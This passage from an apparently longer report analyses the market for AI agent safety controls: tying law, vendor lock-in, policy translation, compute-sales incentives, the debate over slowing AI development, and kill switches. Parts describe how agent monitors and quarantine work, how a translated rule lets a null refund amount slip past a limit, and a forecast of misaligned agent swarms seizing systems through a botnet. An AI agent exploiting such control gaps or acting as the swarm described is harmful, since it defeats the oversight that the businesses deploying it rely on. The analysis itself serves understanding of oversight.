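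The federal appeals court in Washington treated technical integration more favourably in *United States v. Microsoft* in 2001. Microsoft had licensed Windows only with its free browser, Internet Explorer, and had mixed the two programs' code. The court decided that judges should weigh the benefits and harms of ties in platform software, which other programs run on, because adding functions to such software often helps customers. It sent the tying claim back to the lower court, and the government dropped the claim.

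The appeals court still agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, in part by mixing the browser's code with that of Windows and by leaving the browser off the list of programs that users could remove. The browser was free, but that did not settle the tying question. The lower court was supposed to find out whether including the browser had raised the price of Windows.

*After the Breakouts, Nvidia Opens a Hardware-Backed Safety Platform* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the company's agent safety platform "a browser for agents". If a US court accepted the comparison, it would probably follow the 2001 Microsoft ruling and weigh Nvidia's security reasons against any harm to rivals. But that ruling covered software, and how a court would treat a chip is less clear. Some economists want judges to be even more cautious about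 condemning tying. *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* recommends rejecting tying claims when the main product faces competition, and taking a "highly conservative approach" even where harm is possible.

A zero price matters less under European law. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position, and lists a form of tying as an example. In 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for including Windows Media Player in Windows. Microsoft argued that the player was free and that customers could install another. In 2007 what is now the EU's General Court rejected this defence, because customers could not get Windows without the player and its presence on nearly every PC encouraged media companies to use Microsoft's format.

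The General Court took a similar view of Google in 2022. Google had required phone makers that wanted its app store to also install its search app and Chrome browser, though it provided all three for free. The court upheld most of the Commission's decision, including its findings on these ties.

Under EU law, Nvidia could not defend tying BlueField-4 to its processors just by showing that BlueField-4 was free. The European Commission would have to prove that Nvidia was dominant, that customers could not get the processors without BlueField-4, and that the tie was capable of restricting competition. Nvidia could answer that security requires the chip to be built in, but it would need evidence that a separate chip or machine could not do the job as well.

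Even a successful case might not help rivals much. After the 2004 decision, Microsoft had to offer a version of Windows without Media Player, but it charged the same price for that version and almost nobody bought it. In 2025 the Commission instead accepted Microsoft's commitment to sell its Office suites for less without the Teams meeting program, so customers who chose a rival program would save some money. The equivalent for Nvidia would be a cheaper Vera Rubin system with room for another company's monitoring chip, which Nvidia would first have to design.

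## Lock-in to a vendor's safety tools

A customer can choose a safety tool freely and still find it hard to replace. The switching cost is whatever the customer must spend or risk to move to another supplier. The customer is locked in when that cost exceeds the gain from a better or cheaper supplier.

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys the economics of lock-in. Switching costs give a vendor market power over its existing customers, even if it had many rivals when they first chose it. Vendors therefore compete for new customers with low prices and introductory offers, then charge more once those customers are committed.

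Suppose several vendors can each supply a tool for $50,000 a year, and switching between them costs a customer $20,000. In the second year a vendor can charge $70,000, because switching to a $50,000 rival would cost the customer the same amount. Each vendor expects that extra $20,000, so competition pushes the first year's price down to $30,000. The customer pays $100,000 over the two years, the same as if switching were free.

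Farrell and Klemperer accept that this kind of competition can work well, but conclude that it more often favours established companies. Suppose that in the second year of the example, a newcomer offers an equally good tool for $35,000. Switching to it would cost the customer $55,000, including the cost of moving, so the old vendor can keep the customer by charging just under $55,000. If the tools were compatible, the customer would have paid $35,000.

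A vendor that charges everyone the same price has to choose between a high price, which earns more from committed customers, and a low one, which attracts new customers. In a fast-growing market the new customers matter more, so prices tend to stay low. The market for agent controls seems to be at this stage. OpenShell is free, and AWS cut the price of its guardrail content filters by 80% in December 2024. No public evidence shows that any vendor has raised prices for committed users of these tools, but most of the tools are too new for this to be reassuring.

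### One rule in two languages

Suppose the shop wants to move its refund agent from AgentCore Policy to another company's gateway, which uses Open Policy Agent (OPA). This Cedar rule permits refunds of up to $100 to the customer's original card:

```
permit (
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
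)
when {
    principal.hasTag("username") &&
    principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
    context.input.amount_cents <= 10000 &&
    context.input.destination == "original_card"
};
```

In Rego, OPA's language, the rule might be:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.agent == "refund-agent"
    input.tool == "process_refund"
    input.arguments.amount_cents <= 10000
    input.arguments.destination == "original_card"
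}
```

A programmer or an AI model could translate the logic almost line by line in minutes, but the names take more work. In the Cedar rule, the agent's identity comes from an access token that AWS has checked. In the Rego rule, `input.agent` is only a label, so the shop needs a trustworthy program to check the token and fill in the label. If agents could fill it in themselves, any of them could claim to be the refund agent. The tool's name also changes, because AWS puts the name of the gateway's connection in front of it.

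The two languages also treat faulty requests differently. If the amount is null (the field is present but empty), Cedar cannot compare it with 10,000, so the permit does not apply. Rego can compare values of different types and ranks null below every number, so the Rego rule allows the request. If the payment system then treats an empty amount as a full refund, the refund can exceed the $100 limit. Once someone notices the problem, the shop can fix it by adding a line that requires the amount to be a number.

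Cedar's "forbid" rules are also easy to mistranslate into Rego. In Cedar they override permits automatically, but in Rego the programmer has to write that priority into the rules. A translator could correctly copy a ban on refunds above $400 into a rule named `deny` that the new gateway never evaluates.

The shop therefore needs tests, each pairing a sample request with the correct decision. Its existing tests use AWS's identities and tool names, so it has to convert them too. Rules in Dogwood, AWS's language for conditions about earlier actions, are even harder to convert. OPA does not store past requests by itself, so the shop would have to build a reliable record of them and send that record to OPA with each new request.

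### Identities, logs and other ties

Rules are only part of what a customer builds up around a safety tool:

| What the customer has | What moves easily | What the customer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Simple conditions, such as a $100 limit | Names, conditions about earlier actions, and tests |
| Agent identities | Identities from the customer's own directory | Identities the vendor issued, and the settings of every system that trusts them |
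| Connections to tools | Tools that use a common standard | The vendor's own connectors, and stored passwords |
| Logs | The records themselves | Searches and alerts that rely on the vendor's field names |
| Tuned classifiers | Examples that staff have labelled | The tuning |
| Compliance evidence | Past audit reports | Proof that the new controls work |
| Hardware | General-purpose servers | Any monitor that needs a particular chip |

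Logs are cheap to move but awkward to use with a new vendor's tools. The refund agent produces about 4 GB of logs a month, so moving a year's worth would cost about $4 at AWS's usual rate of roughly 9 cents per gigabyte for sending data out. However, an alert for forty $90 refunds to newly opened accounts might depend on fields that the new vendor names differently or does not record. The alert could then stop working without anyone noticing.

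Retuning a classifier takes time as well as money. Suppose the shop has spent months reducing its guardrail's false alarms to 1% of 50,000 honest messages a month, and a new guardrail starts at 3%. The new one would delay an extra 1,000 customer messages a month until staff had tuned it. They could tune it faster with examples from the old system, if they had kept them.

Audit evidence also takes time to collect. A SOC 2 Type II audit, a common type of security audit, covers how well controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year. A company can't produce that evidence for a new gateway on the day it switches, even if the new gateway is better.

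### What moving costs

A larger company with 400 rules might need to rewrite 30% of them. If each of those 120 rules takes six hours to rewrite and test, at $150 an hour, the work costs $108,000, or $36,000 a year over three years.

These figures are illustrative, but they imply a limit on what the vendor can charge. If an equally good rival charges $80,000 a year, the current vendor can charge up to $116,000 before a company planning three years ahead would save money by leaving. If the company expects to use the new tool for six years, the limit falls to $98,000. A rival could also offer to pay for the move, though it would want to recover the money later.

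Switching costs matter for small customers too. If the refund shop has ten rules and must rewrite three to move, the work costs $2,700, or $900 a year over three years. Its gateway, policy checks, guardrail and logs cost about $1,900 a year, so AWS could raise those charges by nearly half before the shop would save money by moving.

AI should make switching cheaper. If an AI model cut the work to one hour per rule, the larger company's bill would fall to $18,000. But a mistake in a safety rule is easy to miss, because it may not interrupt anyone's work. If each of the 120 rewritten rules has an independent 1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, there is a 70% chance that at least one does.

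This risk may matter more than the $108,000 cost of rewriting. If an agent with the wrong permissions could cause $2 million of damage, and switching vendors raises the chance of such an incident by 5.4 percentage points, the expected loss equals that cost. A cautious security chief might therefore stay with a vendor that charges more than the financial limit.

Moving between systems can expose people to fraud. In April 2018 the British bank TSB transferred its customer records from its former owner's computer systems to a new platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. Criminals exploited the confusion, and TSB's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that about 1,300 customers had lost money to fraud. Regulators later fined the bank £48.65 million. Moving an agent's rules is a much smaller job, but attackers could similarly exploit a gap in protection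 during the move.

The safest way to switch is probably to run both sets of controls for a while and allow an action only if both approve it. If a rule is missing from the new gateway, the old one still enforces it. For the refund agent, keeping AWS's gateway and policy checks would cost $7.50 a month. Running two hardware monitors side by side would be much more expensive, because it might require a second set of servers.

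### Does open source prevent lock-in?

A common objection is that nobody can be locked in to software they are free to copy. This is fairly true of OpenShell, because others could maintain its code if Nvidia stopped. Customers also hold their own policy files, and Nvidia suggests keeping these under version control so that people can review and audit them.

OpenShell may make it easier to leave Nvidia's hardware, since the same rules and tests work on AMD servers. But a company that relies on AgentCore has to replace its gateway if it leaves AWS altogether.

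Switching from OpenShell to another sandbox takes work, even though OpenShell is open source. Other sandboxes may not read its policy files, and staff who know its settings would have to learn new ones. Cedar and Dogwood are also open source, but a customer who takes Cedar rules elsewhere still has to replace the AWS identities and tool names in them. An open licence does protect customers if the vendor withdraws the software or raises its price.

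Hardware enforcement locks customers in more tightly. DOCA Vault, another of Nvidia's security tools for BlueField-4, intercepts an agent's file traffic and can block forbidden access. It relies on virtio-fs, a method of sharing files with a server. It does not support S3, Amazon's interface for storing data as separate objects, which many other companies have adopted. A customer whose data is in an S3 store must therefore move it to a supported file system or do without Vault's checks.

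A customer that moves its data to suit Vault becomes tied to a type of storage as well as to a chip. Nvidia named several storage companies as partners at launch, but some announced little specific integration. One partner, MinIO, had promised to use Vault to protect S3 storage. Buyers should ask for a working demonstration with their own storage before relying on a partner list.

### Standards for agents

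Common standards can make it easier to switch vendors because different vendors' products can use the same identities, requests and records. Companies can manage identity with OAuth, which many websites already use to grant limited access, or SPIFFE, which gives programs short-lived cryptographic identities. If the shop's own directory issues the refund agent's identity, a new gateway can be configured to accept it without changes to every other system. Each company still has to decide what "refund-agent" may do, because the standards don't define that.

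The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets the shop keep its refund tool when it changes gateways, though it may have to set up the login again. A related standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers communication between agents. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports that AWS and Microsoft have both added support for MCP and A2A to a range of products. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) adds that AWS promised to accept other login methods on its MCP server, to make the server more compatible with outside AI tools.

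OpenTelemetry similarly provides a common log format for recording what software does, including calls to models and tools. A monitor that uses it can read records from several vendors, but the reason a guardrail blocked a message may still be in a field that only one vendor uses.

Rules also have a partial standard, AuthZEN from the OpenID Foundation, which defines a common format for requests to a policy engine about whether someone may perform an action, and for the engine's responses. A company could then replace Cedar with OPA without rewriting the program that sends the requests. It would still have to translate the rules and check for problems such as the empty refund amount.

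### Rules on cloud switching

The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switch provider each year. Some of them are surely satisfied, but the CMA also found that fees for moving data, incompatible features and a lack of transferable skills locked customers in to their first choice. It did not study agent controls separately, though incompatible features and a lack of transferable skills seem relevant to them too.

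The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives the broadest rights. Cloud providers must help customers switch, and from January 2027 they may not charge for it. The usual transition period is at most 30 days, but the customer can extend it once, which would help a company that wanted to run two sets of controls at the same time.

The Act also covers much of the material around an agent. Customers can export the data that their use of a service generates, which should include most logs. They can also take their digital assets, and the Act's preamble lists security settings and access rights among these, which should cover the refund agent's written rules. The Act probably does not cover the vendor's classifier, because providers can withhold their intellectual property and trade secrets. It also does not require the new provider's gateway to interpret a rule in the same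 way. Providers of basic computing and storage have to help customers achieve equivalent results, but providers of more specialised services mainly have to offer open interfaces and exports in usable formats.

The EU's Digital Markets Act places extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. According to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, the European Commission designated both cloud services on 8 December 2026 and gave their owners six months to comply. The Commission found that proprietary technical features made switching difficult and that heavy investment in AI reinforced customers' dependence.

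The Digital Markets Act gives businesses access to data generated by their use of a gatekeeper's service, which probably includes logs. It does not specifically require gatekeepers to make agent rules portable. The Commission is investigating whether the Act's current obligations suit cloud services, and the investigation could lead to more relevant requirements.

Britain has so far relied on voluntary commitments, which AWS and Microsoft made in March 2026. Both agreed to drop data-transfer fees for British customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses together. These commitments are valuable to a company moving huge databases, but they would save the refund shop about $4 on its logs.

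The CMA's next steps are more relevant to agents. In its October review, it found progress on fees and on direct connections between data centres, but asked both companies to make logins and access easier to manage across clouds (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). In November it sought evidence from developers about access management and Kubernetes (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use*). It plans another review in spring 2027. Better rules on access management could make agent identities easier to move, though the CMA has not proposed anything for the rules that limit what agents do.

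The CMA has also proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would allow the CMA to impose binding requirements on the company. The proposal covers security tools, so it could eventually affect the products that Agent 365 connects to, such as Defender. Microsoft disputes the CMA's view and told Reuters that its products are open and work with others. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

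Nvidia's tools mostly fall outside these measures. The Data Act's switching rules apply to cloud services, so they do not help a company that runs OpenShell on its own servers or wants to replace the BlueField-4 chips inside them. A company that rents Nvidia systems from a cloud provider can use the Act to take its own rules and logs elsewhere, but it can keep using Sentry only if the new provider has BlueField-4.

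## The conflict between restraining agents and selling compute

The refund shop pays for compute by use, so its suppliers earn less when its agent runs less. Some of those suppliers also sell the tools that determine when the agent must stop, which gives them a conflict of interest. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest, such as money, will unduly influence judgment about a primary one, such as a patient's health. By that definition, a conflict exists even if everyone behaves well.

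A conflict of interest can still affect what people do. In 1990 Bruce Hillman and colleagues compared American doctors who owned scanning equipment with doctors who sent their patients to radiologists. For the same complaints, the owners ordered scans at least four times as often. Most of these owners probably believed their patients needed the scans.

### A model of compute sales

A control on agents can change a customer's compute purchases in several ways. It may remove a share *d* of the agents' compute by ending or blocking some of their work. It may use compute itself, equal to a share *u* of what the agents used before. And if it makes the customer trust agents more, the customer may increase its use of them by a share *g*. Purchases then change by:

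(1 + *g*)(1 − *d* + *u*) − 1

Suppose an AI model monitors everything the agents send and receive. It stops almost nothing, so *d* is about 0, and it uses a tenth as much compute as the agents, so *u* is 0.1. If the customer then gives its agents 20% more work, compute sales rise by about 1.2 × 1.1 − 1, or 32%.

Suppose a spending cap cuts the agents' compute use by 30% by ending runs that go on too long, and the cap itself uses almost no compute. Even if the customer gives its agents 10% more work, the vendor's sales fall by 23% (1.1 × 0.7 = 0.77). Much of the lost compute may have been waste, such as an agent repeating a step that kept failing, so the customer could benefit from the cap even though the vendor sells less.

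The table adds two more invented cases. The last column gives the growth in agent use that would keep the vendor's sales the same.

| Control | *g* | *d* | *u* | Change in compute sales | Break-even *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on all traffic | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | +32% | −9% |
| Quarantine that ends 1 run in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | +7% | −2% |
| Staff take over a fifth of cases | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −12% | +25% |
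| Spending cap | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −23% | +43% |

The cap would have to increase agent use by 43% for the vendor to break even. The monitor would raise sales even if it annoyed customers into using agents 5% less.

Vendors therefore gain most from controls that watch agents and let them keep running, and least from controls that routinely stop or slow them. Quarantine is profitable in this example because it rarely happens. The formula also has no term for whether a control works. A monitor that caught nothing would still add 10% to sales as long as customers ran it, and harm to outsiders would matter to the vendor only if it changed how much customers used agents.

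### Spending caps and default limits

A spending cap is a crude safety control as well as a financial one, because it ends any run that uses far more compute than the task should need. The large cloud providers have been slow to offer firm caps. For years, AWS and Google Cloud customers who set a budget mainly got alerts, and had to set up any automatic shutdown themselves. Microsoft has offered a firm cap on Azure accounts that run on free credit, but not on pay-as-you-go accounts.

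Alerts can also arrive late. AWS has typically updated the spending data behind its budget alerts up to three times a day, so an agent could run for eight hours before an alert went out. If 100 agents got stuck in a loop, each sending 30,000 tokens to a model every ten seconds at $1 per million tokens, they would spend about $8,600 in that time.

This record fits the model, but it also has an innocent explanation. Cutting off a whole cloud account could take down a shop's website or put its stored data at risk, and many customers would rather pay a surprising bill. That explanation is weaker for AI models, since refusing an agent's next model call deletes nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both let developers buy prepaid credit, with requests stopping when it runs out unless the developer has chosen automatic top-ups. Both companies sell inference, so charging for compute by use does not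 prevent a company from offering a firm limit.

In December 2026, more than three years after Bedrock's general release, AWS announced that the service would get spending limits. This is further evidence against the most cynical reading. How much the limits help will depend on how quickly they take effect and whether customers have to find and switch them on.

The evidence from default limits is also mixed. When AWS launched AgentCore Runtime in 2025, it ended sessions by default after 15 idle minutes, and after eight hours even if they were still active. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, released the same year, stopped a run after ten turns unless the developer set a different limit. Cloud providers also limit how many tokens a new customer can use per minute, but those quotas mainly protect the provider from fraud and shortages, and customers can usually ask for more.

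OpenShell's defaults are strict about unlisted addresses but lenient about forbidden requests within permitted connections. Both choices make technical sense, so the defaults alone don't show whether sales influenced the design.

### A chip for checking agents

The clearest example of a vendor selling compute for safety is Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX inference chip. In August, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) described it as a way to "supercharge AI agents". On 1 December, Nvidia promoted the same chip for checking what agents do.

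In a technical post that day, Nvidia (2026) calls these checks "a workload in its own right". The post describes an "agent watchdog" that would inspect every user message, call to an outside model and tool use, along with the responses. Decision models, which return a single decision with probabilities instead of text, would do the checking. Nvidia expects tens or even hundreds of decisions in one agent session.

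For the refund agent, which makes eight model calls and five tool calls per case, the watchdog would make 27 checks: one on the customer's message, 16 on traffic to and from the model, and ten on traffic to and from the tools. If each check covered 1,000 tokens, the watchdog would read 27,000 tokens, compared with the 30,000 that the agent's model reads. The value of *u* would be 0.09, close to the figure in the first example, if the safety model needed a tenth as much computing per token as the agent's model, and 0.9 if it were as large as the agent's model.

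Faster checks do have a safety benefit, because the shop might be tempted to skip slow ones. If each of the 27 checks took half a second, they would add 13.5 seconds to every case. According to the post's summary, the chip cut the typical delay by a factor of 11 for Gemma 4 31B, one of Google's open models, in tests with security companies. That would reduce the added time to about 1.2 seconds. The reported factor was about 17 for ModernBERT, a much smaller model, and about 30 for Clef, an open decision model from Cloudflare. These results give some support to the "up to 20x" in Nvidia's press release, but they don't measure accuracy.

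Nvidia is selling a useful kind of control that also suits its business. The risk is that vendors will recommend an AI model for jobs that a written rule could do better, such as enforcing the $100 refund limit. Nvidia gives away a tool for writing such rules, but it has no similar reason to spend money promoting them.

### Shortages, accidents and customers' rules

The model covers only one customer, but a vendor with no spare capacity may not mind if that customer uses less. Suppose customers want 120 units of compute and a cloud provider has only 100. If a cap saves one customer two units, the provider can sell them to another. This was a realistic description of the market in 2025, when both Amazon and Microsoft told investors that they could not add capacity fast enough to meet demand.

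The assumption of a shortage becomes less realistic if caps are popular. If every customer adopted the cap in the example, demand would fall from 120 units to about 92, leaving eight units of capacity idle. Shortages also end as new data centres open. They protect chip makers less than they protect cloud providers, because a provider whose customers waste less compute can delay its next chip order. A shortage also weakens the incentive to build good monitors, since a provider that has sold all its capacity gains little from extra demand.

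A better reason for vendors to want strict controls is that a serious accident could hurt all of them by frightening customers or leading governments to restrict agents. Suppose a strict control would cost each cloud provider 1% of its sales, and that if every provider adopted it, the yearly chance of an accident that cut everyone's sales by 30% would fall by five percentage points. Each provider would then save an average of 1.5% of its sales a year, which is more than the control would cost.

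If a provider with a third of the market acted alone, it would still pay the full 1% but might prevent only a third as many accidents, saving 0.5%. It would do better to wait for the others, who would have the same reason to wait. A law requiring every provider to adopt the control could leave them all better off. A chip maker with 80% of its market would save 1.2% by acting alone, more than the 1% it would pay, which may help explain why Nvidia has done so much on agent safety without a law.

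The argument applies only to accidents large enough to affect the whole market. The vendor has much less reason to care about the refund shop losing $3,600 to false claims, or about a small company that has to repair damage caused by someone else's agent.

Vendors can also point out that customers write the rules. The shop chose its own $100 limit, and AWS has no say in it. This is a good answer for rules about refunds, files and addresses, but customers can write only the rules that the vendor's system supports. The shop cannot enforce a spending limit promptly if the vendor's billing figures are eight hours old, and Dogwood cannot count refunds across separate sessions. The vendor also sets the default for customers who write no rule, and a small shop may never change it.

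### Stakes in AI labs and spending on data centres

Several compute vendors own stakes in the labs whose agents they help to restrain. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and Google also owns a stake. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of its for-profit company. The following month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, running on Nvidia's systems.

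These stakes give a vendor a second way to profit when agents do more work. They could also make it awkward for a vendor to publish bad news. Customers would want to know if a cloud provider had to stop one lab's agents twice as often as another's, but the provider might own shares in the first lab. Nvidia and Microsoft have each backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives them less reason to favour either one but does not reduce their interest in the growth of agents generally. Ownership can also encourage caution, because a disaster would lower the value of the shares.

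Capital spending probably matters more. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion in 2026, Microsoft about $170 billion, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, up to $205 billion. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses.

Data centres cost nearly as much when they are idle as when they are busy. Suppose a provider spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, or $20 billion a year. It also spends $5 billion a year on electricity and staff, and takes in $30 billion in revenue, for a profit of $5 billion. If use fell by 23%, revenue would fall by $6.9 billion. Even if electricity and staff costs fell by the same percentage, the provider would lose $750 million a year. Such a provider has a strong reason to keep its machines busy, and that reason grows as it builds more of them.

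Nvidia does not have to fill most of these data centres, but its sales depend on other companies continuing to build them.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

The same interests affect what vendors want from governments. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

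Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to control. The second was that the Hugging Face breach had shown how a swarm of misaligned agents might behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The essay gives little evidence for the timing of this forecast.

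Amodei proposed that every leading lab give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Under his proposal, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made agreement difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

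Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed three days later at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations," he said (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). He advised the industry to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026). By 18 September he was calling for development "as fast as we can" (CBS News, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026) and putting the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero.

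Huang argues that safety is essential but an engineering problem. Newtalk's *AI發展太快？* (2026) reports Huang saying that companies must build their test environments safely, test their products, and hold back any product they are not confident in. In his view, they do not have to choose between speed and safety. Huang also thinks market pressure and existing product liability law are enough to punish companies that sell defective products, according to 虎嗅网's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the conference.

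Huang's argument has some merit, since the Irregular breaches came from a misconfigured test environment, an engineering fault that engineers can fix. But holding back a product doesn't prevent accidents during testing, which is when the summer's worst known breach happened. His argument therefore depends on every lab building secure test environments, which several had just failed to do.

Calling safety an engineering problem also doesn't show that laws are unnecessary. Making bridges and aircraft safe is an engineering problem, and governments inspect both. Nvidia itself uses outside certifiers for its robotics systems.

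Huang had earlier said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) treats his later call for speed as the opposite of this. The two statements are compatible if each company decides for itself whether it is in control. Amodei wants outsiders to check that judgment and, eventually, companies to be bound by common limits. In his November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that avoiding a loss of control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and Huang's proposal relies on their being willing.

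Each side has accused the other of serving its own interests. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Huang said the lab leaders must have "ulterior reasons" for their warnings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. Limits on everyone's progress could help the leading company. 虎嗅网's commentary similarly pointed out that Nvidia would not want its customers to use fewer chips.

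It is unclear how much Nvidia would lose. Amodei told the Dreamforce audience that businesses may be getting only 5% to 10% of the potential value of existing AI. If so, they could use far more inference even if models improved more slowly, and Nvidia would mainly lose sales of training chips. Nvidia is also an investor in Anthropic, so it would share in any benefit to that company.

Not all sellers of compute agree with Huang. Slashdot cites a report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote an internal memo endorsing more outside testing and warning that companies must take time to make AI safe. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote that Amodei's essay pointed towards "the right path forward". Microsoft and Google both sell compute on a large scale, but they also develop their own models and would suffer more directly than Nvidia from an accident with one.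 A financial interest in compute may influence a company's position on slowing down, but it doesn't determine it.

Nvidia responded officially to the debate when it launched its safety platform on 28 September, saying the industry should "increase the pace of AI safety research and engineering". ABC News reported that Huang wrote on the same day that people would get the full benefit of AI only if they had confidence in its safety. In the compute-sales model, Huang's claim means that *g* is large. That may well be true, and it gives Nvidia a good reason to build monitors, but no reason to support a limit on development, which would work by making companies do less.

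### Kill switches and quarantine

Nvidia sells a system that can cut off an agent within milliseconds, but it has opposed putting kill switches in its chips. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a post on the subject in August 2025, after Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged security risks (MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). American policymakers were also considering requiring hardware that could track or disable chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*).

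NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers or hostile governments could exploit. It compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. Its historical example is the Clipper chip, a US encryption device introduced in 1993 that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government's access made people trust it less.

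The post accepts "optional software features, controlled by the user", such as a phone owner's ability to wipe a stolen phone. Sentry's quarantine feature fits that description. *Nvidia introduces new safety platform for autonomous AI agents* (Kitson, 2026) explains that the customer sets the limits and can quarantine an agent that exceeds them. Quarantine cuts off one agent and leaves the chip working. A mandated kill switch would let somebody else disable the customer's hardware, possibly against the customer's wishes. Nvidia can therefore support quarantine and oppose mandated kill switches without contradicting itself.

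Nvidia's security argument is strongest against secret switches. A switch required by a public law would not be secret, but it could still be dangerous if an attacker gained control of it. Customer-controlled quarantine carries a similar but smaller risk, because an intruder who took over Sentry's controls might be able to shut down all of a company's agents at once.

The distinction also suits Nvidia commercially. A switch that customers control makes agents easier to trust, which helps sell chips. If a government controlled the switch, it could stop customers from using chips they had already bought, which could discourage them from buying more. Customer control also has a practical weakness, because a quarantine button would have ended OpenAI's June run only if the company's staff had been willing to press it, and Hugging Face would not have had one.

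## The antivirus precedent

Microsoft and Intel have both provided security software as well as core PC technology. Microsoft built antivirus software into Windows, and Intel, the dominant maker of PC processors, bought the antivirus company McAfee. Both cases are old enough to show how users and rival security companies fared, but it is too early to tell for AI agent controls.

### The dispute over the Windows kernel

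In the early 2000s, many antivirus programs altered the Windows kernel while it was running. A program could, for example, replace the kernel's routine for opening files with one that scanned each file first. Some viruses altered the kernel in the same way to hide themselves. Microsoft therefore added PatchGuard to 64-bit Windows. It checks the kernel for changes and shuts the computer down if it finds any.

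Symantec, then the largest antivirus company, and McAfee objected in 2006, while Microsoft prepared to release Windows Vista. They also disliked Windows Security Center and wanted to replace it with their own. Mail & Guardian's *Antivirus vendors raise threats over Vista in Europe* (2006) described Security Center as a feature that warns users when a PC has no working firewall or antivirus program. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee joins Vista battle* (2006) reported that McAfee took out a full-page advertisement in the Financial Times accusing Microsoft of shutting security companies out of vital parts of Vista.

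Microsoft had just begun selling its own antivirus product, OneCare, which it said had no more power to alter the kernel than rival products did. A Microsoft executive, Ben Fathi, told eWeek that rivals wanted a less secure system to "keep the patients sick". Analysts at the research firm Gartner thought the rivals had a legitimate concern, since PatchGuard could hamper some of their products but not Microsoft's, IT World Canada reported. PatchGuard made Windows safer, and it put Microsoft at little disadvantage because OneCare did not need the kernel access that PatchGuard blocked.

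The European Commission had fined Microsoft €280.5 million that July for failing to document how Windows computers communicate, and Directions on Microsoft's *New EU Fine and Other Legal News* (2006) noted that the Commission was also examining Vista. In October Microsoft agreed to give security companies a supported route into the kernel and a way to turn off parts of Security Center, according to a contemporary report quoted by Stratechery. Within days McAfee complained that Microsoft had not delivered, CDRinfo reported. Microsoft released the new kernel interfaces with Vista's first major update in 2008, over a year after Vista went on sale.

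### Free antivirus in every PC

OneCare won few customers. In September 2009 Microsoft replaced it with Security Essentials, which Windows users could download for free. Windows 8, released in October 2012, included the same protection under the name Defender and turned it on unless another antivirus program was running.

Free antivirus software existed before Microsoft offered it. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.5984* (2011), its decision on Intel's purchase of McAfee, cites a McAfee estimate that 40–50% of consumers with security software were using free products from 31 companies. Those companies hoped some users would upgrade to a paid version. Microsoft's advantage was that its product was already on the PC.

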